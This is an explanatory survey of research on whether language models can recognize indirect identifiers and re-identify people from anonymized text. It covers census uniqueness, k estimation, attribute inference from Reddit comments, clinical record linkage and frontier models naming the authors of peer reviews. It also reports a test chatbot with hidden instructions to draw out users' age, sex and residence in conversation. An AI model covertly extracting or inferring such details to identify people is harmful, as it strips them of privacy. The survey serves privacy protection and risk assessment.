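# Can Language Models Recognize Indirect Identifiers of Confidential Entities?

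## What is an indirect identifier, and what counts as recognizing one?

An indirect identifier is a detail in a text that does not reveal by itself whom or what the text concerns, but can do so together with other details or with something the reader already knows. Hospitals, courts and companies share many texts from which they have removed the names, and indirect identifiers are the main reason why removing names often hides nobody. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help or harm here. People use them to clean texts before release and to answer questions without giving away a secret, and the same models can work out who an unnamed person is. Whether they recognize the details that matter depends on what one means by recognizing. An invented passage helps to keep the meanings apart:

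> The complaint concerns a veterinarian in the county. She treats mostly horses, earned her degree in Utrecht and plays the cello. Before opening her own practice she worked for the firm that makes the blue pill. She was on call the night the riding school burned down.

Suppose a county has 140 veterinarians. Thirty of them treat mostly horses, nine studied in Utrecht and five play the cello, so no single fact identifies anyone. But only four of the horse vets studied in Utrecht, and only one of those four plays the cello. The three facts together identify her, even though she might tell any of them to a stranger.

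### The basic terms

The veterinarian is the protected entity, the one whose identity the writer wants to conceal. Her full name or license number would be a direct identifier, because either identifies her on its own. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,268 European court cases for testing anonymization software, also classes phone numbers, e-mail addresses and bank accounts as direct identifiers. It lists nationality, employer, personal acquaintances and the number of a person's criminal convictions as examples of indirect identifiers, also called quasi-identifiers, and treats the possible types as unbounded. The lack of a fixed list is a large part of the difficulty, because a program can learn what a phone number looks like, but "cello" looks like any other noun. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025), a study of about 89,000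 discharge summaries from three Scottish hospitals, describes indirect identifiers as "rare, very contextual and nuanced".

A protected entity can be a person, an organization, a planned merger or a secret project. Pilán and colleagues mention organizations, and the passage above includes an unnamed one, the veterinarian's former employer. Most studies concern people, as does the privacy law that prompted many of them.

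Re-identification means linking the text back to its subject. Attribute inference means guessing something about the subject that the text does not state, which a reader can do without identifying them. For example, a reader may guess from "Utrecht" that the veterinarian speaks Dutch and still have no idea who she is. Such guesses can do harm even without a name. Pilán and colleagues point out that if every case in a collection that involves people of one nationality ends in the same verdict, anyone who knows that a certain person of that nationality is in the collection knows that person's verdict.

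The passage is pseudonymized text. Its direct identifiers are gone, but someone could still find the woman. It would be anonymized only if nobody could reasonably identify her. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, describes pseudonymization as weakening the link between data and person, and anonymization as cutting it. Under EU law, only anonymized data is exempt from the data protection rules.

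According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, and the chance of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. The passage about the veterinarian might be anonymous for a distant archive but not for the local newspaper. The guidelines cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a press release. Because its readers included investigative journalists, the judges had to consider what a journalist with research skills could find out. Researchers use the terminology more loosely, and Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators*, call it "somewhat confusing". Studies that describe their output as anonymized usually mean that anonymization was the aim.

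### Revealing without naming

A text can reveal its subject through paraphrase, context or a combination of details. "The firm that makes the blue pill" is a paraphrase that many readers will connect to Viagra and then to Pfizer from general knowledge alone. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, use the sentence "NAME is the president of Ukraine", where blanking the name does not hide who it is. If the country is also blanked, they count 193 remaining candidates, but a mention of the president's acting career elsewhere in the text reduces those to a handful.

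The fire at the riding school would identify the vet only to people who know the context, such as the many villagers who remember which vet came out that night. *Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025) defines nine categories of indirect identifiers for hospital notes, intended to cover what acquaintances, relatives and medical staff would recognize, such as a scar behind the ear or the circumstances of an accident that other people witnessed. The EDPB likewise lists friends, colleagues and neighbors among those who might identify someone. They seldom have access to the data, but they may know things that outsiders don't.

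Context is also the hardest route to test, because the tester needs a source of private knowledge. *DP-IPI* (2026), which presents a method for rewriting clinical texts, had no outside information about its patients, so it used a language model to write some from their admission notes. The simulated attacker therefore had none of the facts that a neighbor might know but the notes left out.

The EDPB uses a street scene to show how common traits can identify someone when combined. Many people on the street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. The mentions of horses, Utrecht and the cello in the passage also identify someone when combined.

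These routes overlap, and technology changes the boundaries between them. A search agent is a language model that can issue web searches, read the results and decide what to search for next. The fire is local knowledge, but if a news report on it names the vet who treated the horses, a search agent can find the name that people in the village already know. *AgentDoxx* (2026) examines how much web search adds to the ability of current models to re-identify people.

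The traditional defense is entity masking, in which software finds and blanks out names, places, dates and similar categories. In the veterinarian's passage, it would probably blank "Utrecht" and leave the cello, the pill and the fire. Papadopoulou and colleagues note that such software misses identifying phrases that are not named entities. It can also remove too much. Pilán and colleagues found that a substantial share of the places, dates and other entities in their court cases could have stayed without noticeably raising the risk of identification. Each needless blank reduces utility, the amount of useful content that survives.

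### From birth dates to film ratings

Research on identifying people from combinations of details began with tables of data. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had compiled the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members, which it gave to researchers and sold to industry without names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge, which gave names, birth dates, sex and postcodes. The governor, William Weld, lived there, and his records were in the medical data. Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-Anonymity* that six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

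Weld's case was not unusual. Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census data in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* to estimate that postcode, sex and full date of birth were likely to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. Rough arithmetic for Cambridge shows why. Two sexes, five postcodes, 365 days and 100 birth years give 365,000 possible combinations, and the city had only 54,805 voters.

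Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method needed to explain the gap from 87%, but suspected the 1990 census tables, which gave ages by postcode only in broad bands. The lower figure is safer to quote because others can check how it was calculated. The 87% figure is still quoted without the correction, for instance in *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of anonymization tools.

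The precision of a detail can matter as much as whether it appears at all. In Golle's figures, the share of people who are unique drops from 63% with a full date of birth to 4.2% with only the month and year, and to 0.2% with the year alone. Golle assumed that births fall evenly over the year. On that assumption, if 100 women of the same age live in one postcode, about 76 of them share a birthday with none of the others.

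Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A table satisfies it if every combination of indirect identifiers in it occurs at least k times, so that each person cannot be distinguished by them from at least k − 1 others. For a single text, it makes more sense to count how many people in the population share the details that the text discloses. In the invented county, "treats mostly horses" and "took her degree in Utrecht" give k = 4, and adding the cello reduces k to 1. Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified when fewer than five people share the details, so by their standard the first two details are enough to re-identify her. Working out k for a real population is a separate problem.

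Sweeney's method relies on the data holder being able to "accurately identify quasi-identifiers", an assumption that bears directly on language models. She conceded that a misjudgment would leave people exposed, but her method starts with the quasi-identifiers already identified. That assumption is reasonable enough for a table with a birth date column.

A data release by Netflix showed how the premise can fail. In 2006 the company published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 unnamed subscribers, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, calculated that eight ratings with their dates would single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They compared the records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and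 found two strong matches. In the stronger one, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the next best. They could not confirm either identity and presented the result as a proof of concept.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's argument applies beyond the two matches. Nobody would have listed a film rating as an identifier, but they reasoned that whatever an attacker knows about a person becomes an identifier for that person's record. Because what attackers know varies from one target to the next, no one can list every identifier in advance. A person or a program has to judge each detail in context, and in ordinary prose must do so without the columns of a dataset.

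### Four abilities that go by one name

A language model could show in several ways that it recognizes the details that reveal who the veterinarian is. It could identify her. It could point out the revealing spans, which are marked stretches of text ranging from one word to a phrase. If it knows her name and must answer questions without revealing it, it could withhold those details too. Or it could rewrite the passage without them, so that nobody can find her but the complaint still makes sense.

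To test identification, researchers ask a language model, called the attacker, to name the subject, then check its answer. They can test a rewritten text the same way, by giving it to the attacker. For pointing out, they usually compare the model's marks with those of human readers and report precision and recall. Suppose the human readers marked five details: the horses, Utrecht, the cello, the former employer and the fire. A model marks four: the horses, Utrecht, the employer and, mistakenly, the word "complaint". Three of its four marks are right, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five details, so its recall is 60%.

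A good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the others. A model may name a well-known person from a general resemblance to something in its training data, or by a lucky guess, and then mark the wrong words. A careful reader can also see that the cello is risky without knowing who plays it. Baroud and colleagues found that three small language models were poor at marking indirect identifiers in hospital notes, and suggested that such models may be better at inferring hidden information than at marking it. They did not test inference, and their models were small even for early 2025 and had no training for the task, so the suggestion is only a hypothesis about language models in general.

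A tool can mark most of the identifying details in a text and still leave the person identifiable. Krčo and colleagues object that recall gives every detail the same weight, so a tool can score well by deleting a person's sex and populous home state while leaving the date of birth. A tool that caught everything in the veterinarian's passage except the fire would have a recall of 80%, but her neighbors would still know who she was. A tool could also protect her completely without recognizing any identifiers, by deleting the whole passage.

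Withholding is different because the hints are in the model's own answers and can add up over a conversation. Someone might ask whether the vet is musical, then where she studied, then which animals she treats, and no single reply would look like a disclosure. This problem existed long before chatbots. Sweeney describes how the US Departments of Defense and Energy declassified aging material on joint projects differently. An official who checked only one of the two partial releases could have found nothing wrong with it, but a reader with both might reconstruct the original in full.

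## How much does a combination of details give away, and can models estimate it?

Usually nobody has counted the people who share all the details in a text, so their number, k, has to be estimated. A writer may be able to look up how many veterinarians a county has and how many people there play in a band, but not how many do both, and has to estimate the combination from the two separate counts.

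### One veterinarian among a million

Suppose a text describes someone in an invented region of 1,000,000 adults as a veterinarian, a woman under 35 and a member of a brass band. One adult in 2,500 there is a vet, one in four is a woman under 35, and one in 200 plays in a brass band. Multiplying the population by each share in turn gives 400 vets, 100 vets who are women under 35, and 0.5 who also play in a brass band. The woman in the text fits the description by definition, so the 0.5 is the average number of other adults who happen to fit it too.

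The same calculation can be done in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so a detail that one person in m shares provides log₂ m bits. The job provides 11.3 bits, age and sex together provide 2, and the band provides 7.6, for a total of 20.9. Singling out one adult among a million takes 19.9 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), so the text provides one bit more than needed. The job alone supplies over half of the total.

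That extra bit does not guarantee that she is unique, because 0.5 is only an average. When many people each have a tiny chance of fitting a description, the number who fit approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With mean λ, the probability of exactly j others is e^−λ λ^j / j!. For λ = 0.5, the probability that no one else fits, making her unique, is 60.7%. The probability is 30.3% for one other person, 7.6% for two and 1.4% for more.

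Someone who finds all the matches and picks one at random has better odds than that, since a guess between two people is still right half the time. With j others the guess is right with probability 1/(j + 1), and averaging over all j gives:

Σ (e^−λ λ^j / j!) × 1/(j + 1) = (1/λ) Σ e^−λ λ^(j+1) / (j + 1)! = (1 − e^−λ)/λ

The last step holds because the second sum includes every Poisson probability except the one for zero. For λ = 0.5, the result is (1 − e^−0.5)/0.5, or about 79%. The table shows how the odds change with what the text discloses, assuming that one adult in ten plays an instrument.

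| Details in the text | Average number of others | Chance that she is unique | Chance that a guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinarian | 400 | practically 0 | 0.25% |
| Veterinarian, woman under 35 | 100 | practically 0 | 1% |
| The same, plays an instrument | 10 | under 0.01% | 10% |
| The same, plays in a brass band | 0.5 | 61% | 79% |

### When details depend on one another

Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, and they seldom are. If half of all vets are women under 35, instead of a quarter, the average number of other matches doubles to 1 and the chance of a correct guess falls to 63%. If brass bands consist mostly of older men, so that only one young woman vet in 1,000 plays in one, the average falls to 0.1 and the chance rises to 95%. The worst mistakes come from details that imply each other. "Has a degree in veterinary medicine" seems to add another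 11.3 bits but adds no information to "veterinarian". The Poisson figures also assume that people are independent of one another, so they are wrong if she has persuaded two young colleagues to join her band.

The correct product uses conditional shares: the share of adults who are vets, the share of vets who are women under 35, and the share of those women who play in a brass band. Each added detail makes the group smaller and a published figure for its share less likely.

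*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) shows how to use a sample to estimate how common such combinations are in tables of data. It uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that represents how common each value is separately from how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. A small sample is enough to estimate how common each value is. The associations require one number per pair of attributes, so 105 numbers for 15 attributes. From these, the model computes p, the probability that a random person has one exact combination of values. In a population of n people, the chance that a person with that combination is unique is then (1 − p)^(n−1), and the chance that a match is correct is (1 − (1 − p)^n)/(np). With p at one in 2,000,000 and n at 1,000,000, the formulas give the same 61% and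 79% as above.

Rocher and colleagues tested a common defense of data releases, which is that published records cover only some of the population, so a record that matches one person might belong to someone else. The Netflix release, for example, covered less than a tenth of its subscribers. They built 210 test populations from census and survey data and trained the model on 1% samples. Its estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. When it gave a particular person a more than 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong in fewer than 7% of cases. An incomplete dataset therefore protects people less than its publisher may think, because an attacker can estimate how likely a match is to be correct.

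The model gives a 58% chance that Governor Weld's combination of birth date, sex and postcode was unique, and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct. If the medical records had also included the fact that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. The paper's best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans, although Rocher and colleagues calculated that figure for Massachusetts.

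Later work on health data uses copulas more directly. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* describes generating an artificial population from the data, drawing an artificial sample from it, and counting how often a match between the two is correct. All these methods need attributes in columns and a sample that represents the population. Krčo and colleagues could apply the Rocher model to text because they wrote their test texts around census attributes, but other texts can contain details that a census doesn't record, such as a mention of a brass band.

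### Measuring what a word gives away

*C-sanitized* (Sánchez and Batet, 2014) instead starts from the protected entity, which may be a person, a disease or a city, and measures how strongly each term in a document points to it. It estimates this from how often terms occur together in a large body of text such as the web. The information content of the entity c is −log p(c), so there is more to reveal about a rare entity than a common one. The pointwise mutual information between c and a term t is log [p(c, t) / (p(c) p(t))], which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. If t never appears without c, this value equals the whole information content of c, and the term reveals the entity completely.

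Suppose that one web page in 1,024 mentions a certain disease, which gives the disease an information content of 10 bits, and that half of the pages that name a certain drug also name the disease. The drug's name then raises the probability of the disease from 1/1,024 to 1/2, a factor of 512, and so reveals 9 of the 10 bits. The basic version of the model allows the drug's name to stay because it leaves some doubt about the disease. A parameter, α, makes the rule stricter: a term must be removed, or replaced with a more general one such as "medication", if it reveals at least 1/α of the entity's information. At α = 2 the limit is 5 bits, which a term reaches when one in 32 of the pages that contain it also names the disease.

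Sánchez and Batet tried this on six Wikipedia articles, including those on HIV, Los Angeles and Catholicism, using hit counts from Bing. They compared the results with the terms a human expert had removed. At α = 1 the program found only 4% to 17% of those terms, partly because the expert also removed words that made the subject likely but not certain. At α = 2 it found 80% to 100%, but its precision fell to between 57% and 88%. They did not test whether a reader could still identify the subject.

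The definition also covers groups of terms. "Immune system", "sexual transmission" and "influenza-like disease" may each look harmless but point to AIDS when they appear together. However, the number of possible groups grows rapidly with the length of the text, and the program that Sánchez and Batet tested checks only single terms. They compensate with a higher α, which removes more of those terms. This works poorly in the veterinarian's case because "brass band" has hardly any connection with her until it appears with her job and age. A limit strict enough to catch it would remove most of the text.

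### Language-model estimates of k

A language model has learned rough figures on a wide range of subjects, and it can judge which details are likely to depend on others. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to estimate k in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, where k is the number of people worldwide who fit what someone has disclosed in an online post or a chat.

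Their method, BRANCH, splits the estimate into conditional shares. The model selects the disclosures that statistics might cover, puts them in order, and decides which earlier ones affect each. It then turns each disclosure into a question with a numerical answer and answers it from memory, and a program multiplies the results. For the veterinarian, the model might estimate the region's adult population and the three conditional shares listed earlier, the last of which nobody publishes. If the model reports low confidence in an answer, it drops a condition and tries again, perhaps by estimating the share of all young women who play in a brass band.

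The test set had 66 Reddit posts and 40 chatbot conversations, each with about four disclosures. Annotators calculated reference values by hand from published statistics. To check their method, they applied it to 100 groups of known size, such as a city's government workers, and their estimates were off by 22% on average.

An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of five of the reference value, so for a true k of 500, anything from 100 to 2,500 counted. BRANCH with OpenAI's o3-mini was correct 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the same model using ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, in which it reasons step by step without the fixed procedure. On posts with four or more disclosures, the gap widened to 74% versus 55%. Two human annotators agreed 79% of the time on the same posts, so by this standard BRANCH came close to human performance.

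A quarter of the chain-of-thought errors that Zheng and colleagues analyzed came from failing to account for dependence between details. In one case o3-mini, reasoning without BRANCH, used 10% as the share of people with social anxiety, although the writer had also mentioned being on the autism spectrum, and the share among people on the spectrum is about 50%. Another 15% of the errors involved details that are each enough to identify someone. Given a unique business name, the model assumed that one person in 10,000 used it and estimated k at 250 instead of 1. In the worst case it estimated k at 2,500,000 when the true value was 1.

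BRANCH reduced the share of cases in which o3-mini seriously understated the risk from 24% to 12%. Nearly half of the remaining errors came from questions too specific to answer well. Looking up the figures online hardly helped, because the first ten search results contained no evidence for 71% of the questions. Disagreement between repeated runs helped identify unreliable estimates. GPT-4o's estimates were correct 86% of the time when they varied little over five runs, and 49% of the time otherwise.

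Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o treat all disclosures as independent. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 48% on Reddit posts but stayed at 67% on chatbot conversations.

A factor of five is a generous margin for the cases that matter most. If the true k is 5, estimates of 1 and 25 both count as correct, though an estimate of 1 means that the person is exposed and 25 means that she is reasonably well hidden. BRANCH with o3-mini was off by 2.0 bits on average, and the human annotators differed by 1.6 bits. The veterinarian's average k of 1.5 and a k of 5 are only 1.7 bits apart. Estimates this rough can be used to separate a risky post from a harmless one, but not to show that a borderline text is safe.

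The models also didn't have to find the disclosures themselves, because people had already marked them. Without those marks, GPT-4o's accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting dropped from about 55% to 50%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well estimate better, but they too have to guess where no statistics exist. Here, k also assumes an attacker who knows every disclosed fact about the person, so when k is 1, a friend who knows the circumstances could identify the writer, but a stranger might not be able to.

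### How much risk the law accepts

Whether a 10% chance of a correct guess is too high is a legal question, and the main laws set no numerical threshold. Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, refers to "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the data holder or anyone else to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Deja vu in data protection*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is in reality insignificant, because the law prohibits the identification or because it would take disproportionate effort. The European Commission has proposed writing that interpretation into law, which Stalla-Bourdillon considers problematic.

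The US health privacy law HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify health data, which the Department of Health and Human Services explains in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Safe Harbor, the data holder removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including "all geographic subdivisions smaller than a state" (quoted in Sánchez and Batet). Under Expert Determination, a specialist in statistical methods must find that the "risk is very small" (quoted in Mondaq) and document the analysis. The expert often considers whether someone could link the data to a source that reveals identities, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020).

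The routes can lead to different results. Suppose the veterinarian's region lies in a state with eight million adults and the same shares. Deleting the region, as Safe Harbor requires, raises the average number of other people who match from 0.5 to 4 and lowers the chance of a correct guess from 79% to about 25%. The holder has then met the checklist's requirement on location and doesn't have to calculate that 25%. An expert would have to consider it, along with whether anyone has a list of vets and a list of band members to compare.

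The best-known threshold comes from health statistics, where England's National Health Service requires k-anonymity with k = 5 for strong anonymization of published data. An estimated average of 5 does not meet this requirement, because the actual number may be lower. In the state of eight million, k averages 5, but under the Poisson assumption there is a 43% chance that fewer than five people fit. To be 95% sure that at least five fit, the average number of people other than the one described would have to rise from four to about eight.

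The UK has kept the wording of recital 26. To apply it, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks data holders to assess whether a "motivated intruder" would succeed in identifying the subject. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which the ICO adopted as guidance in March 2025, describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public records, and willing to question people who know the subject. Examples include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and industrial spies. For valuable data, the holder should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

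The ICO lists "AI tools, such as generative AI chatbot tools" among the obvious sources for such an intruder, along with press archives and other organizations' data releases. Krčo and colleagues read this as a specific requirement to consider language models. The ICO does not specify how capable a model holders should assume, but it tells them to give a method more weight as it becomes cheaper and more feasible. A text that was anonymous when a search took an investigator a week may therefore no longer be anonymous once a model can do the search in minutes.

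The guidance sets no percentage either. It requires a "degree of certainty" that information is about one person and not another, and the mere possibility of an educated guess does not count as a data protection risk, even if the guess is right. A guess at the veterinarian's identity with a one-in-ten chance of being right might fall under that exception, but a guess with a four-in-five chance would be hard to dismiss. The ICO warns that techniques for anonymizing numerical data generally do not work for interview transcripts and other free text, which can require careful human judgment.

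## Can a model work out who is meant from the text alone?

Without web access, a language model has only the text and what it learned in training. It can use these to identify a person or company in two ways. One is attribute inference, where each property that the model guesses from a cue reduces the number of candidates. The other is to recall a match from its training, much as many readers connect "the blue pill" with Pfizer.

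A model can deduce a profile of anybody, but an attacker who wants a name still needs a list of people to compare it with. A model can also recall the name directly, but only if its training data contained enough about the person or enough of their writing. The invented veterinarian is exposed to deduction but probably safe from recall, unless she writes a popular blog.

### Deducing attributes from cues

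GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, placed a commuter in Melbourne from an online complaint about an intersection that included the line "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The comment named no city, but the hook turn is a traffic maneuver used particularly in Melbourne. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The researchers first read the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. The models then read the comments and made three guesses at each attribute.

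GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), with location at 86%. The researchers inferred the labels themselves, and no user confirmed them, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers. Unlike the models, these readers could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases.

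Masking entities only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal attributes. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool and blanked every place, organization, date, age and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Masking worked best where the text more or less stated the attribute, cutting accuracy from 85% to 44%. For attributes that human readers had rated as moderately hard to infer, accuracy fell only from 78% to 64%. The drop was even smaller for the hardest attributes, from 69% to 62%, but that is a difference of one answer, from nine correct out of 13 to eight.

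A model can also draw out cues in conversation. In 224 simulated conversations, a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out its user's age, sex and place of residence got 59% of these attributes right, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. None of these tests identified anyone by name. Staab and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could compare the inferred attributes with voter records, and that the same ability could improve anonymizers.

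### From a profile to a patient

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, carried out the linking step with medical records. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital and used standard software to remove the identifiers listed in HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to use the remaining text to predict the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the neighborhood was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. A simulated attacker used the predictions to filter a database of the whole patient population and picked one of the matching patients at random.

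At best, the attacker picked the right patient 0.34% of the time. Always guessing the most common value of each attribute gave 0.0091%, so the notes made the attack about 37 times as successful. The success rate is low partly because the attributes are coarse. They allow only 5,760 combinations, so if the database held all 170,283 patients, each combination would match about 30 patients on average. Even perfect predictions would then identify the right patient at most 3.4% of the time. A real attacker could use finer details, such as an occupation or an unusual accident, but might also have a less complete database.

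Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to 278 million urban Americans and warn that more than 800,000 people are exposed. The estimate holds only if each attacker searches a pool like this hospital's. In a nationwide list, the same six attributes would match far more people, and a random pick among them would seldom be right.

Their test of what reveals a patient's borough is more troubling for Safe Harbor. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 82.8 with the original notes and 78.4 with the de-identified ones. It still scored 58.6 when given only the diagnosis. Illness varies by neighborhood, and a hospital can hardly delete the diagnosis from a note shared for medical research.

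An earlier attack matched notes to patients without first building an explicit profile. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained two networks together, one to encode redacted notes and the other rows of patient data, so that a note and its patient received similar codes. The system then matched each new note to the closest row in a database of several thousand heart-failure patients. After ClinicalBERT, the best of three redaction tools, had masked everything it recognized as identifying, the system still found the right patient for 9% of the notes, compared with less than 0.1% for a random pick.

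That 9% probably overstates the risk for an ordinary note, because the researchers chose the note for each patient whose opening contained the most database details. The tool may also have missed some addresses or record numbers, so part of the 9% may come from direct identifiers. Both clinical attacks relied on a list that contained the answer and on models trained on the hospital's own notes. An insider is much more likely to have these than a stranger.

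### Recalling someone who fits

A model can often identify a famous person from anonymized text without a list of candidates. The developers of Textwash, an anonymization tool, asked volunteers to describe 20 celebrities, among them Adele and David Beckham. The tool then blanked the names, dates, places and other identifying details in the resulting 1,080 texts. A second group of volunteers read ten texts each and identified the subject of 26% of them. Patsakis and Lykousas gave the same texts to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023. Their prompt told it that the subject was a celebrity but did not list the 20 names. It named the right person 72.6% of the time, and a second try at the failures raised this to 79.7%.

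Many of the model's mistakes were near misses. It mistook Judi Dench for Meryl Streep and Daniel Radcliffe for Daniel Craig, getting the profession and sex right but naming the wrong actor. It also seemed to confuse J.K. Rowling with the singer Sam Smith, which was so odd that Patsakis and Lykousas checked the texts. They found that the dataset's compilers had swapped the labels on eight of them and that the model had been right.

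Results for celebrities are weak evidence about people whom newspapers mention once. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) compared the two situations. They masked the names in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, paraphrased the text and gave models the first 1,000 characters. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right within five guesses for 71% of the pages. The scoring was lenient, since "Max Orwell" would have counted as correct for George Orwell.

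They also tested models on 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court checked the plausible guesses because only it knew the names. Only two small models trained on legal text identified anyone, and both identified the same person. GPT-4 was given only 50 of the rulings and repeatedly answered that the person was not in the text. It may have been refusing to guess, so the result is weak evidence about what GPT-4 could do. No one knew how many of the rulings contained enough information to identify someone.

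To get around that, the researchers identified the people in seven rulings by hand, using newspaper reports. No model could name any of the seven from memory. The researchers then gave GPT-4 access to a fixed collection of about 1,700 news articles, 1,000 of them unrelated to the cases. It identified five of the seven people, though only one by full name. Since GPT-4 could combine the clues once it had the articles, it seems to have failed from memory more because it lacked knowledge than because it couldn't reason about the rulings.

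### What reasoning and repeated guesses add

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, examined how much an attacker gains from longer reasoning and repeated attempts. They used Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, to restore the masked spans in 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Restoring spans is easier to score than naming the person. For each span, a search program fetched relevant passages from a fixed store of documents, and the model proposed a value. That value then became part of the text the model used to restore the next span.

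The order of guessing can therefore matter. A correct guess at the town may help the model guess the name of the local court, and a wrong one may mislead it on later spans. Charpentier and Lison tried going from top to bottom, bottom to top, in random order, and from the span the model was most certain about to the least. No order was much better than the others. Pooling the results of several orders helped more. For each span, they added up the probabilities the model gave each proposed value and chose the value with the highest total. If two runs propose Ankara with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and a third proposes Istanbul with 0.6, they choose Ankara because its total is 0.7.

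They also compared the ordinary model with a version trained to reason step by step before answering. The table shows how many masked indirect identifiers each restored exactly. "One pass" means one run that starts with the easiest spans.

| Documents available to the attacker | Ordinary, one pass | Ordinary, pooled | Reasoning, one pass | Reasoning, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, legal reports and similar texts | 12.7% | 15.2% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
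| The same, plus the original judgments | 40.3% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

Reasoning added 12.5 percentage points when the store contained the original judgments, and fewer than three when it did not. It helps a model use evidence but cannot replace missing evidence. Pooling also helps less when the model reasons, perhaps because reasoning reduces careless mistakes. Reasoning took about 25 times as long. All the figures come from a single run of one small model, so they are a poor guide to how much the largest models would gain.

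### Naming the author of a single text

All of these studies used models that were either small or several years old. The strongest recent evidence concerns writers who may also want to stay hidden, such as peer reviewers, whistleblowers and people posting under pseudonyms. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples.

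The researchers used 18,677 texts that either had never been public with their author's name or were newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs, so that a model could not have memorized the answer. Of these, 15,136 were peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been the conference's program co-chair and ran those tests alone so that the others never saw the reviews. The table shows the percentage of texts whose author each model named, with the number of texts in the headings. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct.

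| Model | ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | Reviews contributed by six researchers (398) | New papers on language processing (120) | New stories and novel excerpts (206) | New Reddit comments (1,258) | New journal reviews (1,559) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8 | 41.2 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7 | 40.7 | 31.7 | 18.7 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
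| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3 | 9.3 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The 55.5% for ICML counts names as matches even if the first name is abbreviated or the middle name is missing. With exact matching, it is 50.2%. Someone picking at random from the 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the model was not given their names. A real attacker would have them, because the conference published a list of its reviewers. When Desai and colleagues added the 3,672 names on that list to the prompt, Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The maximum possible was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

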